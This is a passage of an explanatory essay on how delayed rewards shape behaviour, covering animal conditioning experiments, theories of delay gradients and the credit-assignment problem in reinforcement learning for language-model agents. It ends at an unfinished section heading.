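# Delayed consequences: how far rewards can shape behaviour across time, in animals, people and AI agents

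## What does it mean to shape behaviour by its consequences, and why is delay a problem?

Reinforcement is the process by which a consequence of a behaviour makes that behaviour more likely to happen again. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting will sit more often. A child who gets attention only by shouting will shout more often, whatever the parents intended. Psychologists study this process in animals and people as operant conditioning. Computer scientists have used the same idea to build a family of algorithms called reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to a numerical reward. AI companies now use these algorithms to train systems that write software or operate a computer over long stretches of work.

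Shaping behaviour in this way depends on the consequence affecting the act that produced it, but consequences often come late. A student gets an exam result weeks after deciding how to study, and has done many other things in between.

### The law of effect

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes they could open by working a catch, and timed their escapes over successive trials. His law of effect, set out in *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911), holds that of several responses to the same situation, those "accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction to the animal" become more firmly connected with that situation, other things being equal, and so are more likely to recur. Discomfort weakens the connection. Thorndike defined satisfaction by behaviour rather than feeling, as a state of affairs that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain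 or preserve.

The word "closely" is important here. Thorndike illustrated it, without giving measurements, with four imaginary boxes in which turning a button opens the door after 1, 5, 50 or 500 seconds. He wrote that a cat would learn to escape promptly soonest in the 1-second box, and almost certainly never in the 500-second box. He made the same claim about punishment, saying that a shock works if it comes just as the animal starts down the wrong path but does little or nothing if it comes ten or twenty seconds later. He thought that attention mattered as well as timing, so a cat that happens to nudge the button with its nose while mainly busy clawing at an opening will learn less from its success than a cat that was attending to its nose.

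The psychologist Eliot Hearst explains that, in Thorndike's theory, a reward stamps in a bond between a situation and a response without the animal coming to expect anything. A cat that expects nothing cannot be discouraged by a long wait, so if it fails in the 500-second box, the theory implies that release came too late to strengthen turning the button. A cat that finds a distant reward less attractive may behave the same way, but for a different reason.

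### Contingency and contiguity

Two relations between an act and a consequence are easy to run together. Contingency is dependence: the consequence is more likely if the act occurs than if it does not, or in symbols P(consequence | act) − P(consequence | no act) > 0. Contiguity is closeness in time. They usually go together, but they can come apart:

- A pigeon pecks a key and food arrives a minute later, and food never arrives without a peck. This is contingency without contiguity.
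- Food arrives every 15 seconds whatever the pigeon does, and the pigeon happens to be turning round when it comes. This is contiguity without contingency.

The second arrangement is a real experiment, which the American psychologist B. F. Skinner described in 1948 in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*. He put eight hungry pigeons in cages where a clock swung a food hopper into reach at regular intervals. Six of them developed movements so definite that two observers could agree perfectly in counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like a pendulum. Skinner argued that each bird happened to be doing something when the food appeared, tended to repeat it, and so was more likely to be doing it again when the food next appeared. When he stopped the food for one bird,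 he counted more than 10,000 hops before the habit had largely died out.

Skinner also noticed that a fifteen-second interval between feedings worked very well, and a minute much less so. He suggested that a hundred photographs of a pigeon, each taken two seconds after the food hopper withdraws, would look much alike, while photographs taken after ten seconds would show it all over the cage. The longer the interval, the less likely the bird is to be doing the same thing at two successive feedings.

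Researchers dispute how much the experiment proves. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe two rival explanations. Skinner attributed the birds' behaviour to accidental reinforcement, while John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag proposed that the birds were directing at their surroundings the kind of behaviour that food itself elicits in pigeons. A letter in the Association for Psychological Science's *Letter/Observer Forum* goes further, arguing that the birds' movements are not, on close examination, very individual, and that learning occurs only when a response raises the probability of reinforcement. Skinner, by contrast, had written that conditioning presumably depends only on order and proximity in time.

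If learning depends only on contiguity, a late reward will strengthen whatever behaviour came just before it, and the trainer can prevent this only by giving the reward sooner. If learners are sensitive to contingency, one that compares enough occasions with and without the act could in principle identify the right act despite the delay.

### The claim that consequences can select conduct

Skinner thought the pigeons' rituals came from ordinary conditioning, with nobody choosing which behaviour to reward. If someone did choose, he thought, the same process could produce almost any behaviour of which the organism was physically capable. A pigeon might take days to peck a particular spot on the wall unprompted, so a trainer who wants that peck first feeds the bird for turning slightly towards the spot, then only for moving closer, then only for touching it. With this method, which psychologists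 call shaping, a hungry bird may learn to peck the spot in a few minutes.

Skinner argued in *Selection by Consequences* (1981) that selection of this kind is a cause that operates "only in living things, or in machines made by living things", and that it accounts for the evolution of species, the behaviour of individuals and the evolution of cultures. In a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces, he called a reinforcer the "selecting consequence" and wrote that natural selection has a serious limitation, because it prepares an organism only for a future that resembles the past in which the selecting took place. He thought conditioning corrects this to some extent by selecting further behaviour within a lifetime.

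Shaping behaviour by its consequences is attractive as an engineering method because whoever arranges the consequences only has to recognise the behaviour, not know how to perform it. But the method depends on timing. Shaping a pigeon works because the food arrives within a moment of the movement that earned it. If the food came a minute late, the trainer would instead be reinforcing whatever the bird was doing by then.

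### Three effects of delay

The phrase "delay weakens reinforcement" covers three problems. The first is that the cause becomes unclear. Other acts come between an act and its outcome, so the learner has to work out which one mattered. If you fall ill the day after a six-course meal, you may blame the wrong dish and avoid it for years.

Delay also lowers the present value of an outcome, even when the learner fully understands how to get it, an effect called delay discounting. For example, someone might choose £100 now over £110 in a year, knowing that waiting would bring the larger sum, because the later money is worth less to them today.

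The remaining problem is that feedback is scarce. A game of chess may take forty moves a side and yields one result, so a player who learned only from results would get one lesson for forty decisions. This scarcity has little to do with clock time, because two computers can finish the game in a second and the ratio stays the same.

Delayed rewards can pose several problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. Suppose a saleswoman's only commission is a yearly payment if her region meets its target. Doubling the payment may make up for the wait, but she still won't know which of her several hundred calls made the difference. Telling her that a contract signed in March decided the matter reduces the ambiguity, but she still gets only one result a year to learn from. Paying her a small sum for every call gives her prompt, frequent feedback, but it rewards calls rather than the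 sales her employer wants.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formal terms. The agent is a program that chooses actions, such as moves in chess. The state is its current situation, such as the position on the board. The agent chooses each action according to a rule called its policy, which in current AI is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. After an action, the agent may receive a reward, which is a number. An episode is one complete attempt, such as a chess game from the opening position to the end, and the horizon is the number of steps over which its rewards count.

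The agent's aim is a high return, meaning the sum of rewards from a given step to the end. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return at step *t* is

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 49 steps later adds about 0.61 to the return, but with γ = 0.9 it adds less than 0.006. This resembles delay discounting in people, except that the designer chooses the rate and can remove discounting by setting γ to 1.

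A value function estimates the expected return from a state, v(s), or from taking a particular action in that state, q(s, a). If a win is worth 1 and anything else 0, and the policy wins 60 per cent of its games from a certain position, the value of that position is 0.6. An action's advantage, q(s, a) − v(s), is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state. If a particular knight move from that position leads to wins 70 per cent of the time, its advantage is 0.1.

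Prediction errors link value functions to learning. Suppose the agent makes a move, the opponent replies, and the agent's estimate of the position's value falls by 0.15 to 0.45. No reward has arrived, but the change in value is a prediction error, r + γ v(s′) − v(s), where s′ is the new state. The agent can learn from this error long before the game ends, provided that its value estimates are reasonably accurate.

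### Minsky's statement of the problem

Engineers tried the idea on machines early. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, traces these attempts to a 1948 proposal by Alan Turing and to work in 1954, when Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated a learning network on a digital computer and Marvin Minsky described an analogue one in his dissertation. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, later named the central difficulty the credit-assignment problem. A game of chess or a finished computer program has a definite criterion of success, but each success results from a vast number of internal decisions. If a run succeeds, he asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?"

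If a task involves a million decisions, one way to assign credit is to give each decision a millionth of it. Minsky allowed that this can work when the elements that receive reinforcement are sufficiently independent, but he thought that machines made of such elements were correspondingly weak at solving problems. In a chess game or a computer program, the value of one decision depends on the others. He quoted Allen Newell, another founder of the field, who doubted that "win, lose, or draw" carries enough information for a machine to learn anything in the time available. Newell was concerned that there was too little feedback, while Minsky was asking which decisions it applied to. Both men favoured rewarding subgoals as well as the final result.

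Minsky gave a cautionary example, a system R. M. Friedberg had built to write programs of 64 instructions for a very simple simulated computer. The system ran each program on a small task, such as computing the AND of two bits, and after a success it reinforced each instruction in its position. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have needed. Minsky attributed this to reinforcing instructions individually, when credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that function together.

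### A language model as an agent

Language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants, are now trained to write programs in a similar way. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network is the policy, and the state is all the text so far. Developers turn the model into an agent by letting it issue tool calls, which are short commands to open a file, search the web or run code. Software outside the model carries out each command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A turn is one stretch of the model's output plus the result that comes back. When the model submits its work or runs out of time, a checker scores the final result, often by running tests. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make the tokens in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. Researchers are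 still actively working out how the algorithm should divide the credit among turns and tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of work from January 2024 to July 2026, counts 56 core methods and notes that it may have missed some.

Suppose a web shop displays the wrong delivery date for orders placed near midnight. An agent receives the code and a description of the fault, and works on it for 50 steps, each consisting of one turn with one tool call. It spends the first 11 steps reading files. At step 12 it discovers that a function converts time zones twice, and the rest of the work depends on this discovery. At step 20 it edits an unrelated file, then reverses the edit at step 31. It writes the correction at step 40 and submits the code at step 50. The code is then run against tests the agent has never seen. The only reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

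The tests pass. With γ = 1, the return is 1 at every step, so the return by itself gives the useless edit at step 20 as much credit as the discovery at step 12. Discounting makes this slightly worse. With γ = 0.99, the discovery gets 0.68 and the useless edit gets 0.74 because it comes later. To tell them apart from results alone, the algorithm has to compare many attempts and find that those containing the discovery pass more often. If a step runs to 200 tokens, the agent writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, and the result provides at most one bit of information. For an agent that passes one time in a hundred, the average is about 0.08 bits per attempt.

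No choice of γ helps when a consequence comes after the episode has ended. Suppose the correction at step 40 passes the tests but makes the shop fail when the clocks change in October. The episode ended at step 50, so the failure won't lower the return of any step unless someone includes it in a later round of training.

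## How quickly does a reward lose its effect on animals as the delay grows?

Thorndike guessed at the effect of delay using four imaginary boxes. Later researchers measured it by varying the time between a response and its reward and recording how well animals learned. The resulting curve, which psychologists call a delay gradient, shows how a reward's effect on an earlier act falls as the delay grows.

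### The early rat experiments

In the first experiments, delaying a reward seemed to hardly weaken its effect. In 1917 John Watson found that rats learned to dig through a sawdust barrier just as easily when they then had to wait thirty seconds for their food. Ten years later Warden and Haas found that rats learned a maze no more slowly even with a five-minute wait. But in both experiments the rats waited inside the feeding compartment, next to a food dish with a perforated lid.

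Perin (1943), in *A Quantitative Investigation of the Delay-of-Reinforcement Gradient*, compared these results with experiments by Hamilton and by Wolfe, who kept their animals outside the feeding compartment during the wait and found that a one-minute delay made maze learning much worse. Perin concluded that in the earlier studies the compartment and the food in it had themselves worked as rewards. Such stimuli are called conditioned reinforcers. They reinforce behaviour because the animal has met them together with a reward, or because they predict one. Watson's rats got a conditioned reinforcer immediately, even though they waited thirty seconds to eat.

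Perin trained five groups of rats with reward delays of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 30 seconds, and recorded how long they took to respond on each trial. The 30-second group had 16 rats and the others had 25 each. Rats fed after two seconds sped up more gradually than those fed at once, and were still slower after 50 trials. Tripp and Wickens (2024), in *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD*, cite Perin's work for the estimate that, with natural rewards and no added cues, a reward's effect halves over a delay on the order of tens of seconds.

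G. Robert Grice removed more of the cues in 1948. His rats chose between a black alley and a white one, then waited in a grey compartment that looked the same whichever they had chosen, so it gave no clue to whether they had been right. The gradient became much steeper, and delays of only a few seconds made learning very slow. The comparison with Perin is not exact, though, because Grice's rats had to learn which of two alleys was right, which is harder than learning to make one response more quickly. Barnes lists Grice among the theorists who explained apparent learning across a delay by a chain of events that fills the gap.

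### Acquiring a response and shaping one

Animals can still learn from a reward that comes ten or more seconds late when the delay is unsignalled, meaning that no light, sound or other change marks that the reward is coming. Kennon Lattal and Suzanne Gleeson showed this in 1990 with hungry pigeons and rats that had no previous training. They did not coax the animals towards the key or the lever, but delivered food after a delay whenever an animal happened to respond. Both species learned the response, with unsignalled delays of up to 30 seconds. Rats have also learned to break a light beam at the back of the cage when food came only after 30 seconds.

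Food can make an animal more active in general, so a rise in responding does not prove that it has found the right response. Researchers can check this by adding a second lever that does nothing. When Wilkenfield and colleagues (1992) did so with delays of 16 or 32 seconds, their rats pressed the useless lever more often than the one that produced food. Cardinal and Cheung (2005), in *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*, used a similar arrangement in which each press on the working lever produced one pellet after 0, 10 or 20 seconds. Among rats with intact brains, delay slowed learning and lowered their eventual rate of pressing, but over 14 sessions every group came to press the working lever more than the other.

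The difference may lie in how the two experiments handled extra presses. Wilkenfield used resetting delays, in which another press on the working lever restarted the clock, so only a press on the useless lever could come just before food. If closeness in time to food strengthens behaviour, resetting delays favour the useless lever.

Lattal also tried shaping a new response with delayed food. He succeeded with a delay of 1 second but failed with a delay of 10 seconds, even after more than ten sessions. This was a demonstration by one trainer, without comparison groups, but it makes sense that shaping would be much more fragile than the learning that Lattal and Gleeson observed.

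Delayed food can still strengthen a response that a pigeon already makes, such as occasionally pecking a key. The food also strengthens other things the pigeon does before it arrives, but these vary from one occasion to the next, while the peck is always part of the sequence. Delay is a greater problem in shaping, because the trainer keeps changing which response earns food. If the food comes ten seconds after a slight turn towards the key, it strengthens the turn no more than the movements that followed, and the next step towards pecking may never appear.

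Late rewards can make an animal's existing response more frequent, yet be useless for teaching it a new one. So a designer can't assume that animals can learn any response at the delays at which they learn to press a lever.

Delayed rewards maintain a response more easily than they establish one. Costa and Boakes, in *Maintenance of responding when reinforcement becomes delayed*, trained rats to press a lever for immediate food and then introduced a 20-second delay. These rats kept pressing, while rats that faced the same delay from the start pressed little throughout. In other experiments, however, adding a delay to a well-established response often disrupted it badly and for a long time, and unsignalled delays of a single second have reduced steady rates of responding.

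### Why a pure effect of delay is hard to measure

Delaying a reward usually changes other things too, including how often the animal is rewarded. Suppose a rat earns a pellet every ten seconds by pressing a lever when food comes at once. If each pellet instead arrives 20 seconds after the press that earned it, and presses during the wait earn nothing, the rat gets a third as much food per hour. It may then press less because the food is late or because there is less of it.

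Weil (1984), in *The effects of delayed reinforcement on free-operant responding*, argued that all previous studies of delay and response rate had this flaw. He held the frequency of available rewards constant and varied only the time between response and reward, so that scarcer food could not explain any fall in responding. *Delay of Reinforcement Versus Rate of Reinforcement in Pavlovian Conditioning* (2019) separated delay from reward rate in Pavlovian learning, in which a cue predicts a reward whatever the animal does. Animals responded at similar rates to cues of different overall duration if the reward came 10 seconds after the cue began, but responded less if it came after 40 seconds. Delay therefore had an effect of its own, although this was the delay between a cue and a reward, not between an act and its consequence.

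The delay an animal experiences may also differ from the one the experimenter sets. Suppose food is due 20 seconds after a rat's first press, and the rat presses again at 18 seconds. The food then comes 2 seconds after the second press, and the rat has no obvious way of knowing that the first press produced it. In a 1978 study of pigeons, O. J. Sizemore and Lattal found that the actual delays were consistently shorter than the programmed ones.

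This error can differ between animals meant to be under the same conditions. Cardinal and Cheung were mainly interested in rats with damage to the nucleus accumbens core, a brain area involved in responding to anticipated rewards. These rats learned at least as well as intact rats when food was immediate, but worse when it was delayed. In the 20-second condition, they also experienced longer delays than the intact rats. An animal that presses less often is less likely to press again just before the food arrives, so a slow learner gets fewer of the short delays that would help it learn. Cardinal and Cheung allowed for this by plotting responding against the delays the rats actually experienced, and the damaged rats' responding still fell more steeply as the delay grew.

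A resetting delay removes the problem, because the obtained delay can't be shorter than the programmed one. But it rewards the animal for pausing, since a rat that presses every five seconds under a 20-second resetting delay never gets food. So a low rate of pressing could mean either that the rat has learned very little or that it has learned to wait.

In any delay experiment, the animal does something between the response and the reward. After pressing a lever, a rat may groom, sniff at the food tray or walk to the other end of the cage, and food that arrives then can strengthen these activities at the expense of pressing. When pressing falls as the delay grows, we can't tell from the response rate alone how much of the fall is due to the food strengthening pressing less and how much is due to competition from other activities.

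Experiments that offer a choice measure delay discounting, which is how much a reward loses value to the animal as the delay grows. Oliveira, Green and Myerson (2014) let pigeons choose between 8 pellets now and 16 later, and the birds became indifferent when the larger amount was as little as 10 seconds away. This may have little to do with how well the birds could have learned what produced the reward. *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice* reports that rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and in learning about places, were better than intact rats at learning to press a lever for delayed food. But the same rats were more inclined to take a small immediate reward over a larger delayed one, although they preferred the larger reward when neither was delayed.

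### Results that do not fit one curve

Sizemore and Lattal found that unsignalled delays as short as half a second could raise the rate at which pigeons pecked, rather than slightly lowering it. The likely reason is that pigeons often peck in bursts, so a half-second delay leaves time for another peck before the food arrives. The food then reinforces two pecks in quick succession, and the bird pecks faster. Longer delays lowered the rate, as expected.

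Delay can even help an animal learn to choose the larger reward. House, Peng and Zentall (2020) gave pigeons a choice between a colour worth one pellet and a colour worth two. The birds showed little sign of learning to choose two pellets when a single peck brought the food at once, but they did learn when they had to peck ten times first. The extra pecks delayed both rewards, but they also required more effort and gave the birds longer to look at the colours, so delay may not be the only reason they learned.

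At the other extreme, baboons in Ferster and Hammer's *Variables Determining the Effects of Delay in Reinforcement* (1965) responded for food that came 18 to 24 hours later. Each meal required only a small, fixed number of responses. The experimenters first used a complicated series of procedures to reach workable combinations of delay, amount of food and number of responses. Later experiments showed that they did not need to lengthen the delay gradually, as long as they gave large amounts of food and first used short delays to make sure that the relevant stimuli controlled all the behaviour involved.

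The experiment shows that an animal can keep working for a consequence a day away, which would have been hard to predict from Grice's results with rats. But the delay was signalled, so this is not evidence that food can strengthen an unmarked response from the day before. The baboons also had to learn what the signals meant while the delays were still short.

Taste aversion is harder to reconcile with the ordinary gradient. In the 1960s John Garcia and colleagues, and then Sam Revusky, showed that rats will avoid a flavour if they fall ill an hour or more, and sometimes several hours, after drinking it. One explanation was that the trace of a taste fades unusually slowly. Another was that the rat encounters few other tastes in the interval that it could associate with the illness. Kalat and Rozin (1973), in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, proposed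 that the rat spends the interval learning that the taste is safe, so longer delays weaken the aversion by giving it more time to learn this. They found that after a rat had drunk a solution once without harm, it resisted learning an aversion to that solution for at least three weeks.

These experiments rule out a universal time limit of a few seconds or a minute on animal learning. They don't show that a rat would learn to press a lever for a reward that arrives three hours later, because a flavour is a stimulus rather than an act, and illness is an unusual consequence.

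### How widely the time scales vary

In ordinary laboratory tasks, the effect of a delay depends heavily on the type of consequence. Tripp and Wickens report that when researchers reward rats by stimulating dopamine neurons directly, which removes the cues that come with food, a delay of as little as one second reduces the effect. Punishment weakens over slightly longer delays. In *Delay of punishment highlights differential vulnerability to developing addiction-like behavior* (2024), rats worked for food while accepting electric shocks of increasing strength. They made about 22 responses before giving up when the shock was immediate. A 3-second delay made no significant difference, but the number rose to about 48 with a 6-second delay and about 51 with a 12-second delay.

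The answer can also differ between animals of the same species in the same apparatus. Johansen, Killeen and Sagvolden (2007), in *Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients*, tested eight rats from each of two strains in boxes with 20 holes in one wall. A poke into one of the holes produced a drop of water if enough time had passed since the last drop. The researchers noted how long before each drop the rat had made its various pokes, and how often it repeated them at any time in the next interval. They described the result with the curve

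influence = c e^(−λt) + b

where *t* is the time from the poke to the water, *b* is the chance that the rat would have repeated the poke anyway, *c* is the extra influence of water that comes at once, and λ sets how fast that extra influence fades.

In a strain that researchers use as a model of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, λ was 0.63 per second, so the extra influence halved about every 1.1 seconds. In the comparison strain, λ was 0.38 per second, and the influence halved about every 1.8 seconds. These figures pool all the rats in each strain. Johansen and colleagues estimated a larger overall difference: water affected only the last second of behaviour in the first strain and reached about four times as far back in the second. Both gradients are far shorter than the tens of seconds attributed to Perin's rats, but here the water always came immediately after a poke, and any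 earlier poke competed with that one.

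## Why does delay weaken learning?

A delay gradient shows how much less effective a late reward is than a prompt one, but it doesn't show why. The most obvious explanation is that some record of the act fades while the animal waits. In other explanations, time has no direct effect, and learning weakens because other things happen during the delay, because responding and reward are less closely linked overall, or because the delay is long compared with the usual wait between rewards.

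These explanations all concern how an animal learns what leads to a reward, rather than how much it values a delayed one. Much of the evidence comes from Pavlovian experiments, because an experimenter can control exactly when a cue comes on but not when a rat presses a lever.

### A fading trace

Food that arrives a second after the act that earned it can strengthen the connections between brain cells that were active during the act only if those connections still differ in some way from their neighbours. Neuroscientists call this temporary difference an eligibility trace.

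Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, describe the idea with two equations. The first gives the trace *e* at a synapse, the junction between a sending cell and a receiving cell:

de/dt = η f(x) g(y) − e/τ

Here *x* is the activity of the sending cell, *y* is the state of the receiving cell, η is a learning rate and τ sets how slowly the trace fades. Because the first term is a product, the trace grows only when both cells are active together. The second equation gives the strength of the synapse, *w*:

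dw/dt = e × M(t)

*M* is a third factor, such as a burst of the chemical dopamine when an animal gets an unexpected reward. Without it, the trace fades and the synapse doesn't change. If *M* is negative, perhaps because a reward was smaller than expected, the synapse weakens. Dopamine reaches many synapses at once, so learning relies on the trace to single out those that contributed to the reward. Only synapses that still have a trace will change.

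This three-factor rule implies a delay gradient. If dopamine arrives in a short burst *D* seconds after the cells were active, the change in the synapse is proportional to e^(−D/τ), where e is now the mathematical constant. If τ is one second, a one-second delay leaves 37 per cent of the effect and a three-second delay leaves 5 per cent.

Experiments on slices of brain tissue support the rule. *Origins of altered reinforcement effects in ADHD* (Johansen, Killeen and colleagues, 2009) describes one in which joint activity weakened synapses in the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, but strengthened them if it coincided with a pulse of dopamine. In 2014 Sho Yagishita and colleagues measured how late the dopamine could be. They used light to activate synapses and dopamine fibres separately in slices from mice, and watched the dendritic spines, the tiny bulges on a receiving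 cell where signals arrive. Dopamine enlarged the recently active spines only if it came roughly 0.3 to 2 seconds after the activity. *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity* (Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020) describes the window more loosely as a few seconds.

Yamaguchi, Maeda and colleagues (2022), in *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens*, looked for the same window in behaviour. They played mice a half-second tone and delivered a drop of water to their mouths at various times around it. Over a session of 200 trials, the mice learned to lick at the tone if the water came within a second of its start, but not if it came after two seconds. Blocking an enzyme that synapses need in order to change prevented this learning when done in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, but not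 in the prefrontal cortex. The researchers found the same time limit when they replaced the tone with direct stimulation of the fibres that enter the nucleus accumbens, so the limit did not come from the time the brain takes to process a sound.

The main difficulty is that animals often learn across much longer delays, such as 30 seconds for the pigeons and rats in Lattal and Gleeson's experiments. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest several reasons. A sequence of events may build up a larger trace than a single brief tone does. Other parts of the brain have slower traces, lasting about 5 seconds in the neocortex and 10 minutes in the hippocampus. An animal may also hold an event in working memory by keeping brain cells active. Finally, dopamine cells come to respond to the earliest cue that predicts a reward, so a cue during the delay can trigger dopamine earlier.

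Each suggestion is plausible, but together they make the theory hard to test, because some combination of traces and memory could fit almost any delay gradient. The evidence for the synaptic trace is strongest for one fast kind of learning in one part of the brain.

### Competition for credit

Johansen and colleagues, including the psychologist Peter Killeen, argue that delay weakens learning because it multiplies the possible causes of a reward. Suppose that one of two events can happen at each step before the reward. There are two possible histories one step back, four two steps back, and 2^n *n* steps back, which makes 1,024 at ten steps. If the animal has a fixed amount of credit and spreads it evenly over the histories, each history's share halves with every additional step.

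With *a* possible events per step, the share falls as a^(−n) over *n* steps. As a function of time, this becomes c e^(−λt), the falling part of the curve that described how water affected rats' earlier pokes. *c* is the credit available at the start, and λ is the natural logarithm of the number of states the animal evaluates each second, so the gradient is steeper when the animal evaluates more states per second. In a variant where total credit is fixed, a steeper curve must also start higher to keep the area beneath it the same.

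A fading trace gives a curve of exactly the same shape. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to change the elapsed time without changing the number of events, or the reverse. Killeen did this with five pigeons. Each bird saw a rapid series of red and green lights and then had to judge which colour had been more common. He worked out how much each light had influenced the judgement by checking how often the judgement matched the colour at each position in the series.

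In Killeen's experiment, the last lights in a sequence had the most influence, and lights more than about six places from the end had little. Each light lasted 425 milliseconds. When Killeen lengthened the gaps between lights from 75 to 425 milliseconds, influence still fell by the same amount per light. If time had caused the forgetting, influence should have fallen more per light with the longer gaps. Johansen and colleagues conclude that events, not time, caused most of the forgetting.

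The test was milder than the almost sixfold increase in the gaps suggests, because the time from the start of one light to the start of the next grew by only 70 per cent, from 500 to 850 milliseconds. The birds also had to remember lights to make a judgement, rather than work out which of their own actions had earned food.

In an experiment by Williams, rats pressed a lever for food that came 30 seconds later. For one group, a light came on for five seconds just before the food, and these rats learned less well than rats that saw no light. Apparently they credited the light with food they would otherwise have credited to the press. When the light came on straight after the press instead, rats learned better than those that saw no light. A trace that fades with time alone would not explain why the same light helped just after the press but hurt just before the food.

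The theory's arithmetic is open to question, though. An animal lives through only one of the 1,024 possible histories, and that history contains ten events. Credit has to fall exponentially only if the animal weighs whole sequences. If it compared single events, its problem would grow far more slowly. Events are also hard to count outside such experiments. A rat sniffing its way across a cage could be counted as doing one thing or twenty, so researchers can adjust the count to fit the gradient they find.

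### A weaker correlation

Suppose a rat presses a lever often in some periods and rests in others, and each press brings food 20 seconds later. It may be unclear which press produced which pellet, but over an hour the busy periods still bring more food. In 1973 the psychologist William Baum proposed that animals are sensitive to this relationship. He wanted to replace a law of effect based on how close together in time single events occur with one based on the correlation between behaviour and its consequences over extended periods.

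Delay weakens such a correlation by moving rewards out of the periods in which the animal earned them. If an animal adds up its presses and its food over windows of *W* seconds, and a press is equally likely at any point in a window, food that comes *D* seconds later lands in the same window as the press with probability 1 − D/W. With one-minute windows, 92 per cent of the food lands in the same window after a 5-second delay, 67 per cent after a 20-second delay and none after a full minute. *Why Do Individuals Seek Information* formalises an idea related to Baum's, in which reinforcement changes behaviour in proportion to the covariance between the behaviour and the reinforcer over several episodes. If late rewards fall in the wrong episodes, the covariance drops and the animal learns less.

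Experiments on contingency provide the best evidence that learning depends on correlation. Robert Rescorla showed in the 1960s that pairing a noise with electric shocks is not enough to make rats fear the noise (Gallistel, 2025, *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*). If shocks come just as often when the noise is off, the rats don't learn to fear it, however many shocks coincide with it. Those shocks are as close in time to the noise as they are when shocks come only during the noise, so closeness alone can't explain why rats learn in one case and not the other.

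However, a correlation over minutes can't explain why very short delays matter. Moving food by half a second hardly changes how much of it falls within a one-minute window, yet unsignalled delays of half a second or a second can change how fast pigeons peck. Shorter windows would solve this problem but make it harder to explain learning with a 30-second delay. *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules with a Molar View* sets out Baum's later theory, in which the competitive weight of an activity depends on variables such as the rate, amount and immediacy of reward, each raised to its own power. Because immediacy is a separate term, the formula allows for the effect of delay without deriving it from a correlation.

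### Delay relative to the wait between rewards

A ten-second delay may be long if food comes every 20 seconds and short if it comes every 20 minutes. In 1977 John Gibbon and colleagues reported evidence that how quickly pigeons learn depends on the delay relative to the time between feedings. *Information, certainty, and learning* (Harris and Gallistel, 2026) describes the two experiments, in which 41 groups of pigeons learned that a lit key predicted food. The time from the light to the food, *T*, ranged from 1 to 64 seconds, and the gap between trials from 6 to 768 seconds. The researchers counted how many trials each bird took to reach the point of pecking the key on three out of four consecutive trials.

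Birds needed more trials to learn when the food came later and fewer when the trials were further apart. Lengthening the delay made no difference if the gap between trials grew in proportion. A later analysis, which added data from 11 other experiments, used the ratio *C/T*, where *C* is the full time from one reward to the next and *T* is the delay. Once the ratio was above about 4, doubling it halved the number of rewards the birds needed to learn.

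If the number of trials is N = kT/C, where *k* is a constant, then the total training time is N × C = kT, which doesn't depend on the spacing between trials. Under this rule, delay doesn't prevent learning, but ten times the delay requires ten times as many hours of training.

Gallistel explains why a ratio might matter by treating a cue as information about when the next reward or punishment will come. In his example, an animal spends six hours in a box, hears a noise and gets a shock one second later. Six hours is 21,600 seconds, so the noise cuts the expected wait for a shock by a factor of 21,600 and provides log₂ 21,600, or 14.4, bits of information. If shocks come at random at an average rate λ, the uncertainty about when the next one will come is 1 − ln λ. Subtracting the uncertainty during the noise from the uncertainty in the box as a whole leaves the logarithm of the ratio of the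 two rates.

Gallistel explains learning about acts, as well as cues, by comparing two rates of reward. For an act, these are the rate looking forward from the response and the overall rate. Both are measured per second, so the units cancel and learning should depend only on relative times. Food that comes 3 seconds after a press, when rewards are 30 seconds apart on average, gives a ratio of 10. So does food that comes 30 seconds after a press when rewards are five minutes apart. Gallistel concludes that events can become associated however far apart in time they are, and that there are no decaying eligibility traces.

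A ratio rule could still explain why the mice of Yamaguchi and colleagues learned at one second but not at two. With water half a second after the start of the tone, the mice first showed reliable learning between trials 41 and 60. Under the ratio rule, water at two seconds should take four times as many trials, or roughly 160 to 240. The session ended at trial 200, so the apparent cut-off may be learning that was too slow to show in one session. The slice experiments are harder to reconcile with the ratio rule because they measured a short window directly, although a window in a slice need not set the limit for a whole animal.

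For decades, some studies of rats and mice found an effect of the ratio, while others found only an effect of the delay. Harris and Gallistel tried to settle the matter by training 14 groups of rats with ratios from 1.5 to 300, with delays and spacing chosen to be uncorrelated. Rats with higher ratios began responding after fewer trials, but the relationship was shallower than in pigeons. By the least strict of the three criteria, doubling a large ratio cut the number of trials by about 38 per cent rather than by half.

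The same experiment helps to explain the earlier disagreement. The ratio affected how soon the rats began to respond, but their response rate after long training depended on the delay itself and was higher when the delay was shorter. A study that measured response rates could therefore find an effect of delay and miss the effect of the ratio. This may be why response rates in *Delay of Reinforcement Versus Rate of Reinforcement in Pavlovian Conditioning* varied with the delay from cue to food rather than with the rate of reward.

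### Looking back from each reward

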